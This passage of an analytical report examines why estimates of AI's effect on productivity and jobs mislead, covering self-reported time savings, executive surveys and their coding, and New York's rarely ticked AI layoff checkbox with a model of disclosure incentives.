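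A deployer is in the same position as the winners in McKenzie's study. The respondents' answers did not correctly rank which groups gained most from winning, so a deployer's estimates might not be useful even for identifying which teams benefited most.

Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2020), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, found something similar for job training. Using data from an experiment on a large US programme under the Job Training Partnership Act, they found that participants' opinions of the programme were unrelated to estimates of how much it had helped them.

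People did, however, rate the programme more highly if they had received more intensive services, if they were doing well afterwards, or if their situation had improved since they joined. Smith and colleagues describe the participants as "lay scientists" who try to work out the programme's effect but find it difficult. The signs they relied on are reasonable, but all of them can mislead. For example, people often sign up for training when they have just lost a job, and many would have found another one anyway. Someone who compares before and after will credit the training with the whole recovery.

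A company that buys an AI system during a bad year can make the same mistake. If business then improves, the AI will seem to be the cause, especially if the company spent a lot of money and staff time introducing it.

Managers rely on such opinions because proper evaluations are expensive, and the same is true at most companies that use AI. This expense was one reason Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (2021), extended the research to two more US programmes.

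### Why the estimates go wrong

One cause is that people forget how much work it takes to use the AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict how long they would need for short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you note. Other people then did the tasks, randomly assigned to work either alone or with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

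| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Time saved | 56 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The predictions for working alone were good, and almost all of the error was in the predictions for working with AI. People using AI spent about 49 seconds writing prompts and 38 seconds on the response. On the easier versions of the tasks, AI made them 10 seconds slower. The METR developers made the opposite error after their trial. They knew their times with AI but misjudged how long they would have taken without it. Someone deciding whether to buy a system is more likely to misjudge the time with it, while someone reporting on a system already in use is more likely to misjudge the time without it.

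Time spent checking is easy to leave out for the same reason. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, staff said checking took longer with Copilot for 30% of presentations and 29% of code reviews. The person who saved the time may not know about the extra checking if a colleague does it.

Another cause is that people confuse effort with time. In the same experiment, those who worked with AI rated the tasks about a quarter less demanding, though they were only 8% faster. A companion paper, Yu, Cheng and colleagues' *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), also found lower effort with no overall difference in time, and suggests that the lower effort may explain why people misjudged the time. An hour spent reading an AI's suggestions may feel shorter than an hour of hard thinking. However, people who could choose whether to use AI reported slightly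 more effort when they used it, and METR's developers gave mixed accounts.

Less effort is a real benefit, but it is a mistake to report it as time saved. After METR's first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and some of them may have been happy to work a little more slowly if the work was easier. An employer might also value easier work if it makes staff less tired or more likely to stay.

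People get worse at estimating what would have happened without a system as their memories of working without it fade. When a company first introduces a system, its staff have recent experience of doing the job without it. Two years later they may remember mainly the worst days, and new employees will never have worked without the system. The job may also have changed, so even accurate memories may be of work that nobody does any more.

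More experience with AI doesn't reliably correct these errors and may make them worse. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone. Those who had used AI were then more likely to choose it for easy tasks (44.5% versus 27.7% of the time) and less likely to agree that working alone was faster. In the companion paper, frequent AI users made errors just as large as everyone else's. All these tasks took a few minutes, so people may learn more from longer work, where a failure can waste an afternoon. However, the developers in METR's study had experience with longer work, and it did not correct their estimates.

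### When the estimates are good

People are fairly good at judging how long familiar work will take. The METR developers' forecasts were informative about which tasks would take longest, even though they were wrong about AI's effect. Forecast and actual times had a correlation of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Yu and colleagues' participants predicted their unaided times to within about 5 seconds on average.

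Large effects are also easier to judge correctly. Both the diaries and the timed test at the Department for Business and Trade showed a clear saving on summarising reports. If a task used to take most of an hour and now takes ten minutes, someone can misremember the old time badly and still be correct that the AI helped. If the claimed saving is only 10%, a much smaller memory error could make that conclusion wrong.

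People who believe that AI saves them time are sometimes right. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which AI design tools cut total time by 20%, while participants rated the work 16% easier. Product managers got most of the gain. Professional designers had no statistically significant saving overall and saved time only on the most complex task. A company that asked only its managers would have learned accurately how much time they saved, but would have had a poor estimate for its designers.

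This suggests asking people for the parts of the calculation they know. Staff can record how long each task takes, including the time spent on prompts and corrections. They can start before the system arrives, while their work is still unaided. Afterwards, the company can pick a small share of ordinary tasks at random and have staff do those without AI. This is easy if it starts early, but METR's second experiment shows how difficult it can become once people no longer want to work without the system. An executive asked what AI did for the whole firm seldom has such records and has to combine hundreds of these estimates into a single number.

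## How company surveys turn impressions into figures

An executive who answers a survey about AI has to fit an impression of the whole firm into one of a few answer choices, which researchers then convert into numbers and average. The CFO Survey, run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, is a good example because its researchers published the questionnaire and the coding rules. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 734 senior finance executives at US firms, surveyed around the end of 2025. On average, the executives thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% that year, but their answers about revenue and employment implied a gain of only 0.6%.

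### Who answers, and what they can see

Most of the respondents were chief financial officers (CFOs). A CFO knows the firm's revenue, payroll and software bills, but doesn't see how long a clerk takes to write a letter. CFOs hear about time savings from managers, who may be guessing themselves. They may not know about some AI use at all, because staff can use free chatbots that never appear on a bill.

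Knowing a firm's accounts isn't enough to determine how AI affected them. The median firm in the sample had revenue of $46 million, so a 1% effect on revenue would be $460,000, which ordinary changes in prices or customers could easily hide.

Researchers usually get one answer per firm, which leads to what they call single-respondent error: the answer reflects the person who gave it as well as the firm. We can split each answer into three parts:

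answer = true effect + error that respondents share + error particular to this respondent

Averaging mostly cancels the errors that differ from one respondent to the next. With about 700 answers that vary as much as the CFOs' did, the margin of error on the 1.8% is only about a quarter of a percentage point either way. But averaging doesn't reduce the error that respondents share. If most executives overestimate AI's effect, as METR's developers did, surveying 70,000 of them would shrink the margin of error, but the average would still be wrong.

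Surveying a different group of people can reveal some of this error. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and asked about 3,000 US employees the same questions. The employees reported that AI had raised sales per worker at their firms by 0.49% over three years, about twice the US executives' figure of 0.24%. The employees also thought AI had added jobs, while the executives thought it had cut a few. The two groups came from separate samples, so some of the gap may come from differences between their firms. Surveying several people at the same firm would be a better test.

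Neither group had much experience with AI to base its answers on. The executives used AI for about 1.5 hours a week on average, and 28% of them didn't use it at all. The employees averaged about 1.8 hours.

### From a ticked box to a percentage

Executives in the CFO Survey estimated how their firm's use of AI had affected labour productivity, total employment, revenue and other outcomes over the previous 12 months. For each outcome, they picked a range, which the researchers converted to a number.

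| Answer | Value in the average |
|---|---|
| Increased by more than 10% | 15% |
| Increased by 5.1% to 10% | 7.5% |
| Increased by 1% to 5% | 3% |
| Little to no change | 0 |
| Decreased | The same values, with a minus sign |
| Unsure or not applicable | Left out |

Suppose 100 CFOs answer the productivity question. Sixty tick "little to no change", 30 tick 1% to 5%, eight tick 5.1% to 10%, and two tick more than 10%. If these answers are counted as 0%, 3%, 7.5% and 15%, the average is 1.8%, the same as the real result, although most of these firms reported little to no change. If every firm's true gain were at the bottom of its range, the average would be about 0.9%.

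The ranges distort small effects most, and an effect of around 1% is quite plausible this early in AI's spread. If AI raised output per worker by 0.5% at every firm, and every CFO knew this, they would all tick "little to no change" and the published average would be zero. If the true gain was 1.5% everywhere, they would all tick 1% to 5% and the average would be 3%.

"Little to no change" also covers two situations, and both count as zero. One CFO may have compared teams with and without AI and found no difference, while another may have no idea and tick the box by default. Few respondents admitted to being unsure. In the March 2026 version of the paper, which covers a slightly larger sample, 699 of 748 gave a usable answer about productivity in 2025. Even if the other 49 had gained nothing, the average would only fall to about 1.7%. The missing answers are therefore a smaller problem than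 the zeros, an unknown number of which may be guesses.

### Non-response and weighting

In the March version, 603 of the 748 responses came from the CFO Survey's regular panel of about 2,500 executives, a response rate of 24%. Some panel members had probably left their jobs or stopped answering, and the rate was 45% among the roughly 1,330 who had taken part at least once in 2024 or 2025. The other 145 responses came from Duke alumni and from executives at firms connected to Nasdaq or to Financial Executives International, a professional body.

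The panel answers questions about the economy every quarter, so its members didn't join because of an interest in AI. Enthusiasts are therefore less likely to dominate the results than in a survey that recruits people to talk about AI. Some CFOs may still have skipped this round because their firms had nothing to report.

The researchers then weighted the answers so that the mix of firms matched the US economy by industry and size, giving firms with more employees more influence. This hardly changed the productivity figures, but it raised the cut in employment that firms expected from AI in 2026 from 0.1% for the average firm in the sample to almost 0.4%, because large firms expected cuts while small ones expected slight growth.

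Weights can't correct for differences among firms of the same size and industry. If mid-sized banks that are pleased with AI answer more often than those that aren't, giving mid-sized banks the correct weight won't remove the error.

Baslandze and colleagues use these weighted answers to estimate that AI will reduce US employment by 501,836 jobs in 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from about 262,000 to 741,000. Readers could easily forget that this six-digit figure is based on ticked boxes such as "decreased somewhat". The interval reflects the chance that a different sample of firms would have answered differently, but not the chance that the executives are wrong about what AI will do.

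### Two gains from the same executives

The CFO Survey produced two estimates of AI's effect on productivity. The perceived gain is the executives' direct answer about output per worker. The researchers calculated the implied gain from two other answers:

implied gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

If a CFO says AI raised revenue by 3% and left employment unchanged, the implied gain is 3%. If the CFO reports a 3% rise in output per worker but no change in revenue or employment, the perceived gain is 3% and the implied gain is zero. In the March version, Baslandze and colleagues report average perceived and implied gains, which show the same gap for the previous year and the year ahead.

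| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gain | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied gain | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Gap | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |

At least three-quarters of firms had an implied gain of zero or less in 2025, so the 0.6% comes from a minority of them.

The researchers think the gap probably comes from delayed revenue and quality improvements that sales figures don't yet capture. A design team that works faster in 2025 may finish a product that earns nothing until 2026. A help desk that gives better answers may keep customers who would otherwise have left a year later. The researchers also suggest that staff may be quicker at some tasks while still spending a lot of time experimenting with AI and learning to use it. In that case, executives could be right about the tasks but overestimate how much the firm as a whole has gained so far.

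As evidence for a delay, Baslandze and colleagues note that the perceived gain for 2025 roughly equals the implied gain for 2026 in all four sectors they compare. This is suggestive, but the 2026 figure is a forecast the same executives made in the same questionnaire. Executives who were too optimistic about productivity in 2025 could easily be so about revenue in 2026.

The rival explanation is that executives overestimate how much AI has helped. They depend on reports from staff, which are probably too high, given the experiments on perceived and measured gains. Executives who have approved spending on AI may also want to believe it worked. The researchers mention optimism as a general limitation of surveys but don't test whether it explains the gap.

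The answer ranges could also explain part of the gap. Suppose AI raises a firm's revenue by 0.8% and reduces its employment by 0.8%. Output per worker rises by about 1.6%, so a CFO who answers every question correctly will tick 1% to 5% for productivity and "little to no change" for the other two. The perceived gain is then recorded as 3%, the midpoint of the range, and the implied gain as zero. The researchers repeated their calculation using the bottom and then the top of each range, and the gap remained. But this check would not rule out the problem if they still counted "little to no change" as zero.

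Following the same firms for another two years would help show whether the gains were delayed or overestimated. If the gains were real but slow to reach revenue, firms that reported large gains in 2025 should have faster growth in revenue per worker in 2026 and 2027 than similar firms that reported none. If the executives overestimated the gains, there should be little difference. Successful firms may be both more willing to buy AI and more likely to grow anyway, so the comparison would have to account for this. A company could avoid this problem by introducing AI in some branches before others, in random order.

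Testing the quality explanation requires other data, such as error rates, repeat purchases, or ratings by customers who don't know whether staff used AI. Counts of finished work, such as claims settled or orders shipped, would show whether people were producing more even if revenue hadn't changed.

The implied gain of 0.6% depends on the executives' judgment of what would have happened without AI, just as the 1.8% does, because they estimated how much of the change in revenue and employment was due to AI. Nobody calculated it from company accounts, although the March version's abstract calls it a measured gain. The gap between the two figures shows that the executives' answers aren't consistent in any simple way, but we can't tell from it which figure is closer to the truth, and both could be too high.

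### Why another careful survey found less

The executives in *Firm Data on AI* reported much smaller effects. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. The average reported productivity gain was 0.29%. Since only 11% of executives reported any effect on productivity, the average among those executives must have been a gain of roughly 2.6%.

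The share of firms reporting no effect on either jobs or productivity could be as low as 79%, if up to 10% reported an effect on jobs and a different 11% reported one on productivity. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that nine in ten reported neither. An earlier version of the paper, Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026), put the share at "over 80%".

Executives answered this survey and the CFO Survey at about the same time, and the Atlanta Fed helped run the CFO Survey and the US part of this one. Baslandze and colleagues consider the results broadly consistent, but 1.8% in one year is about six times as much as 0.29% in three years.

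The wording probably explains much of the difference. The CFO Survey asked about "output per worker", which executives could take to include faster drafting or better decisions. *Firm Data on AI* asked about the volume of sales per employee. A firm whose lawyers finish contracts sooner but win no new clients could truthfully report a gain on the first question and none on the second. The 0.29% figure is therefore more comparable to the CFO Survey's implied gain of 0.6%, which also depends on sales.

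The remaining difference is harder to explain, because a three-year effect should normally include the most recent year. Executives may have trouble remembering how the firm worked three years ago. The CFO Survey also asked firms that had spent money on AI to rate their reasons, including improving labour productivity, before it asked whether productivity had improved. This may have made them more likely to say that it had.

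The coding also matters, though less. *Firm Data on AI* used only five ranges. It counted any gain under 5% as 2.5% and any larger gain as 7.5%, so a firm that reported a 20% gain would count half as much as it would in the CFO Survey. If we apply these values to the 100 imaginary CFOs above, their average falls from 1.8% to 1.5%.

An average across countries also depends on how each country is weighted. Yotzov and colleagues weighted each country by its number of responses. About 2,500 German firms answered, compared with 602 Australian ones, so Germany counted for about four times as much. The weighting made little difference to the average for past productivity, because firms in three of the four countries gave similar answers. It matters more for the next three years, when US executives expect a gain of 2.25% and German executives 0.87%. Weighting by the size of each economy would raise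 the average of 1.4%.

Neither survey can rule out a small, widespread benefit. If AI saved everyone at a firm ten minutes in a 40-hour week, the gain would be 0.4%. Few executives could see that in their sales, so they could reasonably answer "no effect", even though the same gain across an economy would save a lot of work.

### How one change of wording nearly doubled AI use

Wording can also change the answer to a much easier question, whether a firm uses AI at all. Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau's regular Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked businesses whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. In November it began asking about use in "any of its business functions". The share of firms reporting AI use then jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

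The share of firms reporting AI use rose that month because the survey question changed. A furniture maker that used a chatbot to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Under the new wording, the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

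Weighting has a similarly large effect. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the same Census survey, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting by employment raised the figure to 32%, because large firms use AI more. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the typical business and the second comes closer to describing the typical worker's employer.

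*Firm Data on AI* put US use at 78% over the same months. Its figure was also weighted by employment, and the survey showed executives a list of technologies, including robotics and image processing, instead of asking one general question. A list reminds people of technologies they might not think of as AI. The St. Louis Fed thinks a similar difference may help explain why European surveys find more AI use than the Census survey does.

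A manager can check whether the firm uses AI by asking around or looking at invoices, but nobody can look up how much AI changed the firm's revenue. Answers about revenue can therefore vary even more with the wording of the question. An agency that wants to follow AI's effects over time should keep its questions the same, or ask both the old and new versions for a while when it changes them.

### Checks against outside records

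Researchers have checked many of the executives' other answers, with fairly good results. UK firms' answers about their sales and employment closely match their published accounts. In both surveys, firms that expected faster sales growth generally achieved it, though in one comparison in *Firm Data on AI*, each extra percentage point of expected growth went with only about half a point of actual growth. Yotzov and colleagues also show that growth in their surveys rises and falls with official statistics. But they first adjusted the survey figures to match the official average and spread, so this comparison doesn't test whether the levels were right.

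These checks make it unlikely that the respondents were careless or didn't know their businesses. But they don't test whether the executives can tell how much of their growth came from AI, which is the kind of question McKenzie's prize winners got wrong.

Company accounts could help test executives' judgments about AI. Yotzov and colleagues have already linked the UK answers to firms' accounts and found that firms with faster productivity growth in 2025 were more likely to use AI. This could mean that AI raised productivity, or that growing firms had more money and attention to devote to it. A more direct test would be whether firms that credited AI with a gain later grew faster than similar firms that used AI and reported no gain.

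Denmark has the best link so far between what people say about AI and what official records show. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect, such as accounting, journalism and software development. In the latest round, in late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. The researchers linked their answers to government records of each worker's pay, hours and occupation.

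They then compared how pay changed for chatbot users and for similar people who didn't use chatbots, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (users' pay after − users' pay before) − (non-users' pay after − non-users' pay before)

If users' monthly pay rose from 40,000 to 42,000 kroner while non-users' pay rose from 38,000 to 40,000, the estimated effect of chatbots is zero, because both groups' pay rose by 2,000. Users earn more, but they already did before chatbots arrived. The method relies on the assumption that pay in the two groups would have risen equally without chatbots. This makes it less reliable than random assignment but much more reliable than asking people.

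Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbots' average effects on pay and recorded hours were close to zero, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 2%. This was true even for workers who used chatbots every day or reported substantial productivity gains. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided chatbots and trained people to use them, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

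Payroll records can't establish that these workers were wrong about the time they saved. In the survey, 85% of chatbot users said they put saved time into other tasks, which would leave their hours unchanged. Their employers may also have kept the benefit instead of raising pay. The average saving was also small, at 3% of working time according to Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), an earlier version of the study. To test the workers' claims directly, the researchers would need to know how much each workplace produced, but their data on firms' revenue stopped in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

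The Danish records are more useful for checking claims about jobs. Employment of young workers fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, as it had in the US. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't and found no difference in hiring, departures or total employment, including among young workers. Chatbot use at these workplaces therefore doesn't explain the fall, though an employer or journalist might reasonably have thought it did. The records end in December 2024, so they can't show whether the more capable AI systems companies have adopted since have had a different effect.

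## How incentives and self-serving attribution change the reported cause

The executives who answered these surveys had little to gain from a wrong answer, because the researchers published averages rather than named firms' answers. A company explaining itself to shareholders, staff or a regulator has more at stake, because the cause it gives can affect its share price or union relations.

*Self-serving attribution* is the tendency to credit oneself for good results and blame outside causes for bad ones. For example, a retailer might attribute a good year to its new AI pricing system and a bad year to the economy. It could be right both times, but if nearly every retailer does the same, some of them are probably wrong.

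### What companies tell their shareholders

The classic evidence comes from a study of annual reports, *Attributions in the Board Room*. Bettman and Weitz (1983) classified the causes that companies gave for their results in the letters to shareholders of 181 American reports from 1972, when the economy was growing, and 1974, when it was in recession. Companies were more likely to give outside, temporary or uncontrollable causes for bad results than for good ones.

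In *The Justification of Organizational Performance*, Staw, McKechnie and Puffer (1983) also found many self-serving explanations in shareholder letters. Share prices tended to rise after letters that played up the company's part in good news. Investors may have found these letters convincing, or companies with good prospects may have written more confident letters.

Companies could produce this pattern without vanity or intent to mislead, because they know more about what they control. Managers expect their plans to work. When sales rise as planned, the plan is the obvious explanation, but when sales fall, managers look for something the plan didn't allow for, which is often outside the company. Bettman and Weitz considered both this explanation and the self-serving one, and their data didn't clearly favour either.

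Under either explanation, someone who relies on the letters makes the same error. If sales at similar retailers without AI grew just as fast, a letter that credits the pricing system with the growth is probably wrong, whether the chief executive wanted to look clever or knew much more about the system than about the competition.

Attributing layoffs to AI can please investors, who may see a sign of efficiency, but anger staff and politicians, who may see a company replacing people with machines. In early 2024, the chief executive of the delivery company UPS said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. According to Fortune (2024), a UPS spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had not explicitly linked it to the layoffs.

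### The bank that gave its AI too much credit

Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to withdraw a claim of this kind. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. It said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, admitting it had not properly considered everything relevant when it decided it didn't need the jobs.

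The bank may have been right about the 2,000 calls. Suppose staff answered 50,000 calls a week last year, and without the AI they would now have to answer 55,000. If the AI takes 2,000 of those, staff still have 53,000 to answer. They have less work than they would without the AI, but the bank needs more people than it did last year.

The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week was also weak support for cutting 45 jobs. It works out to about nine calls per person per working day, which seems too few for a full-time job in a call centre.

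The mistake came to light within weeks because 45 people stood to lose their jobs and had a union to argue for them. If the bank had claimed only that the AI made customers happier, probably nobody would have had a reason to check.

### No AI layoffs in New York

In January 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced that the state would ask employers about AI when they gave notice of large layoffs. Clark and Foreman's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements* says she wanted real data on how technology affects workers, but notes that the proposal gave no guidance on how to present the information. That month, Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned that employers might be reluctant to admit that AI had eliminated jobs.

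The state added the question in March 2025. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and those who tick it must name the technology.

No employer ticked the AI checkbox on New York's layoff notices in the first year. By February 2026, the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* noted that the employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI tools. In May, National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) again reported no AI layoffs among more than 160 companies. Employers gave other reasons, such as economic conditions, bankruptcy, relocation or the end of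 a contract.

A count of zero sets a limit on how common a positive answer could be. Let q be the share of employers like these that would tick the box. If they decide independently, the chance that all 160 leave it blank is (1 − q)^160. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)^160 = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/160) ≈ 1.9%

A quick approximation, dividing 3 by the number of employers, also gives 1.9%. Dividing by the 750 notices instead would give a misleading 0.4%, because one employer may file many notices and is likely to answer them all the same way.

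Even the 160 employers may not have decided independently. If they took advice from only 20 law firms, and each firm told all its clients to leave the box blank, there were only 20 independent decisions, and the upper limit would be about 14%.

The more serious problem is that q combines two unknowns. An employer ticks the box only if AI or automation contributed to its layoffs and it is willing to say so. If a is the share of employers for which technology contributed, and d is the share of those that would disclose it, then

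q = a × d

The data limit only the product. The table shows how high d could be for different values of a, if the employers decided independently.

| Employers whose layoffs involved AI or automation | Most that could be willing to disclose it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 93% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 9% |

If technology contributed to layoffs at only 2% of employers, nearly all of those employers could be honest and the state could still have received no positive answers. If it contributed at 20%, more than nine in ten of those employers would have not reported it. More blank forms would lower the upper limit on the share of employers that report a role for technology, but they wouldn't show whether that share is low because technology rarely contributes or because employers rarely disclose it.

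### The count from public announcements

Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026) gives the firm's totals for all cuts in *Challenger Report*, and Giella gives the figures for cuts that employers attribute to AI.

| January to November | Cuts with AI as the stated reason | All announced cuts | AI share |
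|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 4.7% |
| 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |

Companies attributed 2.6 times as many cuts to AI as before. AI's share of all cuts more than quadrupled, partly because the total fell by 41%. Government cuts, which had been very high in 2025, fell by 92%.

The contrast between the 142,393 and New York's zero is less dramatic than it looks. Most of New York's first year fell in 2025, when companies blamed AI for a much smaller share of cuts. Revell (2026) reported in *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* that AI was the leading stated reason in March, April and May 2026, but New York's first year was ending by then. If 4.7% of the 28,300 workers in the New York notices had lost their jobs to AI, that would be about 1,300 people, and one or two large employers could account for all of them.

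The two counts also use different units: Challenger counts jobs, while the New York calculation counts employers. If one company blames AI for cutting 10,000 jobs and 99 others cut 400 each for other reasons, AI accounts for about 20% of the jobs but only 1% of the companies. If 1% of New York's employers had AI layoffs and all reported them honestly, there would still be a 20% chance of finding none among 160 employers.

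Some announced cuts will never lead to a layoff notice. In November 2026, for example, Procter & Gamble said it planned to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Whatever its reason for the cuts, a company with several years to reach such a target can make some of them by not replacing people who leave.

Public counts may also include layoffs in which AI took over nobody's work. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker*, a separate list of layoffs at technology companies, includes cuts that companies or the press attributed to AI, whether the company wanted to fund AI investment, replace people or respond to disruption in its market. A software company that lays off 500 salespeople to pay for computer chips can tell investors that AI was the reason and still leave New York's box blank, because no technology replaced the salespeople. Both answers are defensible, although the first could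 easily mislead someone trying to measure automation.

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a useful standard from Challenger and the labour data firm Lightcast: a company that cites AI for job cuts should name the work that AI changes. Staff can dispute a claim like "AI now drafts our product descriptions", and outsiders can investigate it. A statement that the company is reorganising around AI is much harder to check.

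### Rare layoffs or rare admissions?

The best evidence that AI layoffs were rare comes from employers who had less reason to hide them. The New York Fed surveyed firms in New York and northern New Jersey in August 2025. AI use had grown noticeably over the previous year, but very few firms reported laying anyone off because of it, and firms were more likely to retrain workers than dismiss them. The national surveys of executives also found small effects on employment.

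Some firms told the New York Fed that they were hiring less because of AI. A company that stops recruiting junior analysts doesn't have to file a layoff notice, so New York's layoff form could miss most of AI's effect on jobs even if every employer answered honestly. The state legislature has passed a bill that, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), would require many employers to report each year on jobs they had left unfilled because of AI and on workers it had displaced. In late August, supporters were still urging the governor to sign the bill.

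There are also good reasons to doubt the blank forms. The state asks only whether technology "contributed", which should include layoffs where it played a small part. If technology had contributed at 5% of the employers, and all of them had said so, the chance of 160 blank forms would be about 1 in 3,700.

Some companies are more open about AI's effect on jobs when they address other audiences. Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* quotes Oracle, a cloud computing company, as saying in its annual report that deploying AI has "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". It also quotes a memo in which Amazon's chief executive expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce by making it more efficient. The memo makes Amazon a good employer to ask for more detail, but it doesn't prove that Amazon's answer in New York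 was false, because the memo was about the future and the notices were about particular layoffs.

Companies that publicly blame AI for job cuts could also be the ones exaggerating. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the story of AI replacing software engineers rests on "AI-washing", in which companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. An employer that hired too many people might rather blame AI than admit its mistake. Narayanan cites New York's layoff notices as evidence, but his argument works only if employers answer the state more truthfully than they answer the public. This is plausible where a false answer has legal consequences, but it's not clear that wrongly leaving a box blank has any in New York.

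No employer ticked the box in the first year, probably in large part because AI-related layoffs were rare, as the New York Fed's survey also suggests. Rarity is unlikely to explain the whole result, because AI had to contribute only a little for an employer to tick the box. If no employer ticks it in the second year either, after companies have blamed AI for a fifth of announced cuts nationally, it will be much harder to believe that employers are answering fully.

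The state could learn more by starting with employers who have publicly blamed AI for a specific round of layoffs and checking the notices they filed for those layoffs. If the box is blank, the state could ask the employer to explain the difference. This would show whether employers give different causes to different audiences, but it would miss companies that kept quiet about AI both in public and in their notices.

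### When it pays to disclose

A simple model helps to explain why an employer might leave the box blank. Suppose that disclosing AI's role in a layoff costs a company D, for example through bad publicity or a dispute with a union. If the company conceals AI's role and someone discovers it, the company pays D anyway, plus an extra cost F for having hidden it. Let p be the chance of discovery. Disclosure costs D for certain, and concealment costs p × (D + F) on average. A company that cares only about its own costs will disclose when

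D ≤ p × (D + F), or p ≥ D / (D + F)

If D is $2 million and F is $1 million, the company will disclose only if the chance of discovery is at least about 67%. If F rises to $10 million, the threshold falls to about 17%. If concealment carries no extra cost, F is zero and the threshold is 100%, so the company will disclose only if it is certain to be found out.

New York may be close to this last case. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the checkbox as mandatory. But National Law Review points out that the state never amended the underlying law, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure whether to report AI as one contributing factor or only as the sole cause. An employer that leaves the box blank can later say it misunderstood the question, which makes a penalty less likely.

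California's requirement is now law, but Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the new law leaves existing penalties unchanged. A New York bill would impose civil penalties of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations, or up to $900,000 for a violation lasting 90 days. In the example with D at $2 million, a $900,000 fine would still leave the threshold at 69%.

Large penalties do little to deter concealment if discovery is very unlikely. To prove that a company concealed AI's role, an investigator has to look into the layoff and show that AI contributed to it. If the chance of an investigation is 30%, and investigators can establish AI's role in 20% of investigations, p is 6%. With D at $2 million, F would have to be more than $31 million before disclosure became the cheaper choice. More detailed notices could raise p. The New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence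 Workforce Impact Transparency Act* (2026), a bill introduced in January, would require employers to describe the technology and, if known, give the estimated percentage of positions affected. An investigator could then compare the details with software contracts and job descriptions.

The cost D can also be negative. If investors reward a company for using AI to cut staff, the company gains by disclosing, even if nobody would otherwise have found out. It may also be tempted to credit AI for layoffs that had nothing to do with it. The same company could face a positive D on a state form and a negative D on a call with investors, so the model predicts that it will mention AI to investors and leave it off the form. This fits the difference between New York's notices and the public announcements, although it doesn't show that any particular employer reasoned this way.

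Reputation makes the costs harder to estimate. A company that deals with the same regulator every year may disclose a small embarrassment so that the regulator will believe it about larger matters. In the model, these repeated dealings raise F, because being caught misreporting once makes every later statement less credible. The effect is much weaker for a company that is about to close or leave the state.

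The model also treats a company as a single decision-maker weighing costs. In practice, someone in the human resources department may tick the box because the answer is yes. Staff who know the truth can also tell a union or a journalist, which raises the chance of discovery. But managers may revise an honest employee's answer, and a lawyer may advise the company to leave an optional question blank because a yes could become evidence in a lawsuit. Where the law clearly requires an answer, the lawyer is likely to insist on an accurate one, since a false statement would create a bigger legal problem than the layoff.

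Finally, the model assumes that the company knows what caused the cuts. If nobody there has traced them to software, a higher penalty for concealment won't make the notice more accurate.

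## How the cause of a single incident is decided

New York can at least count how many employers tick its box, but an outage or an accident happens only once, and whoever investigates it has to decide what would have happened that day without the AI system. Average risks help less with that decision than one might expect.

### What average risks imply about one event

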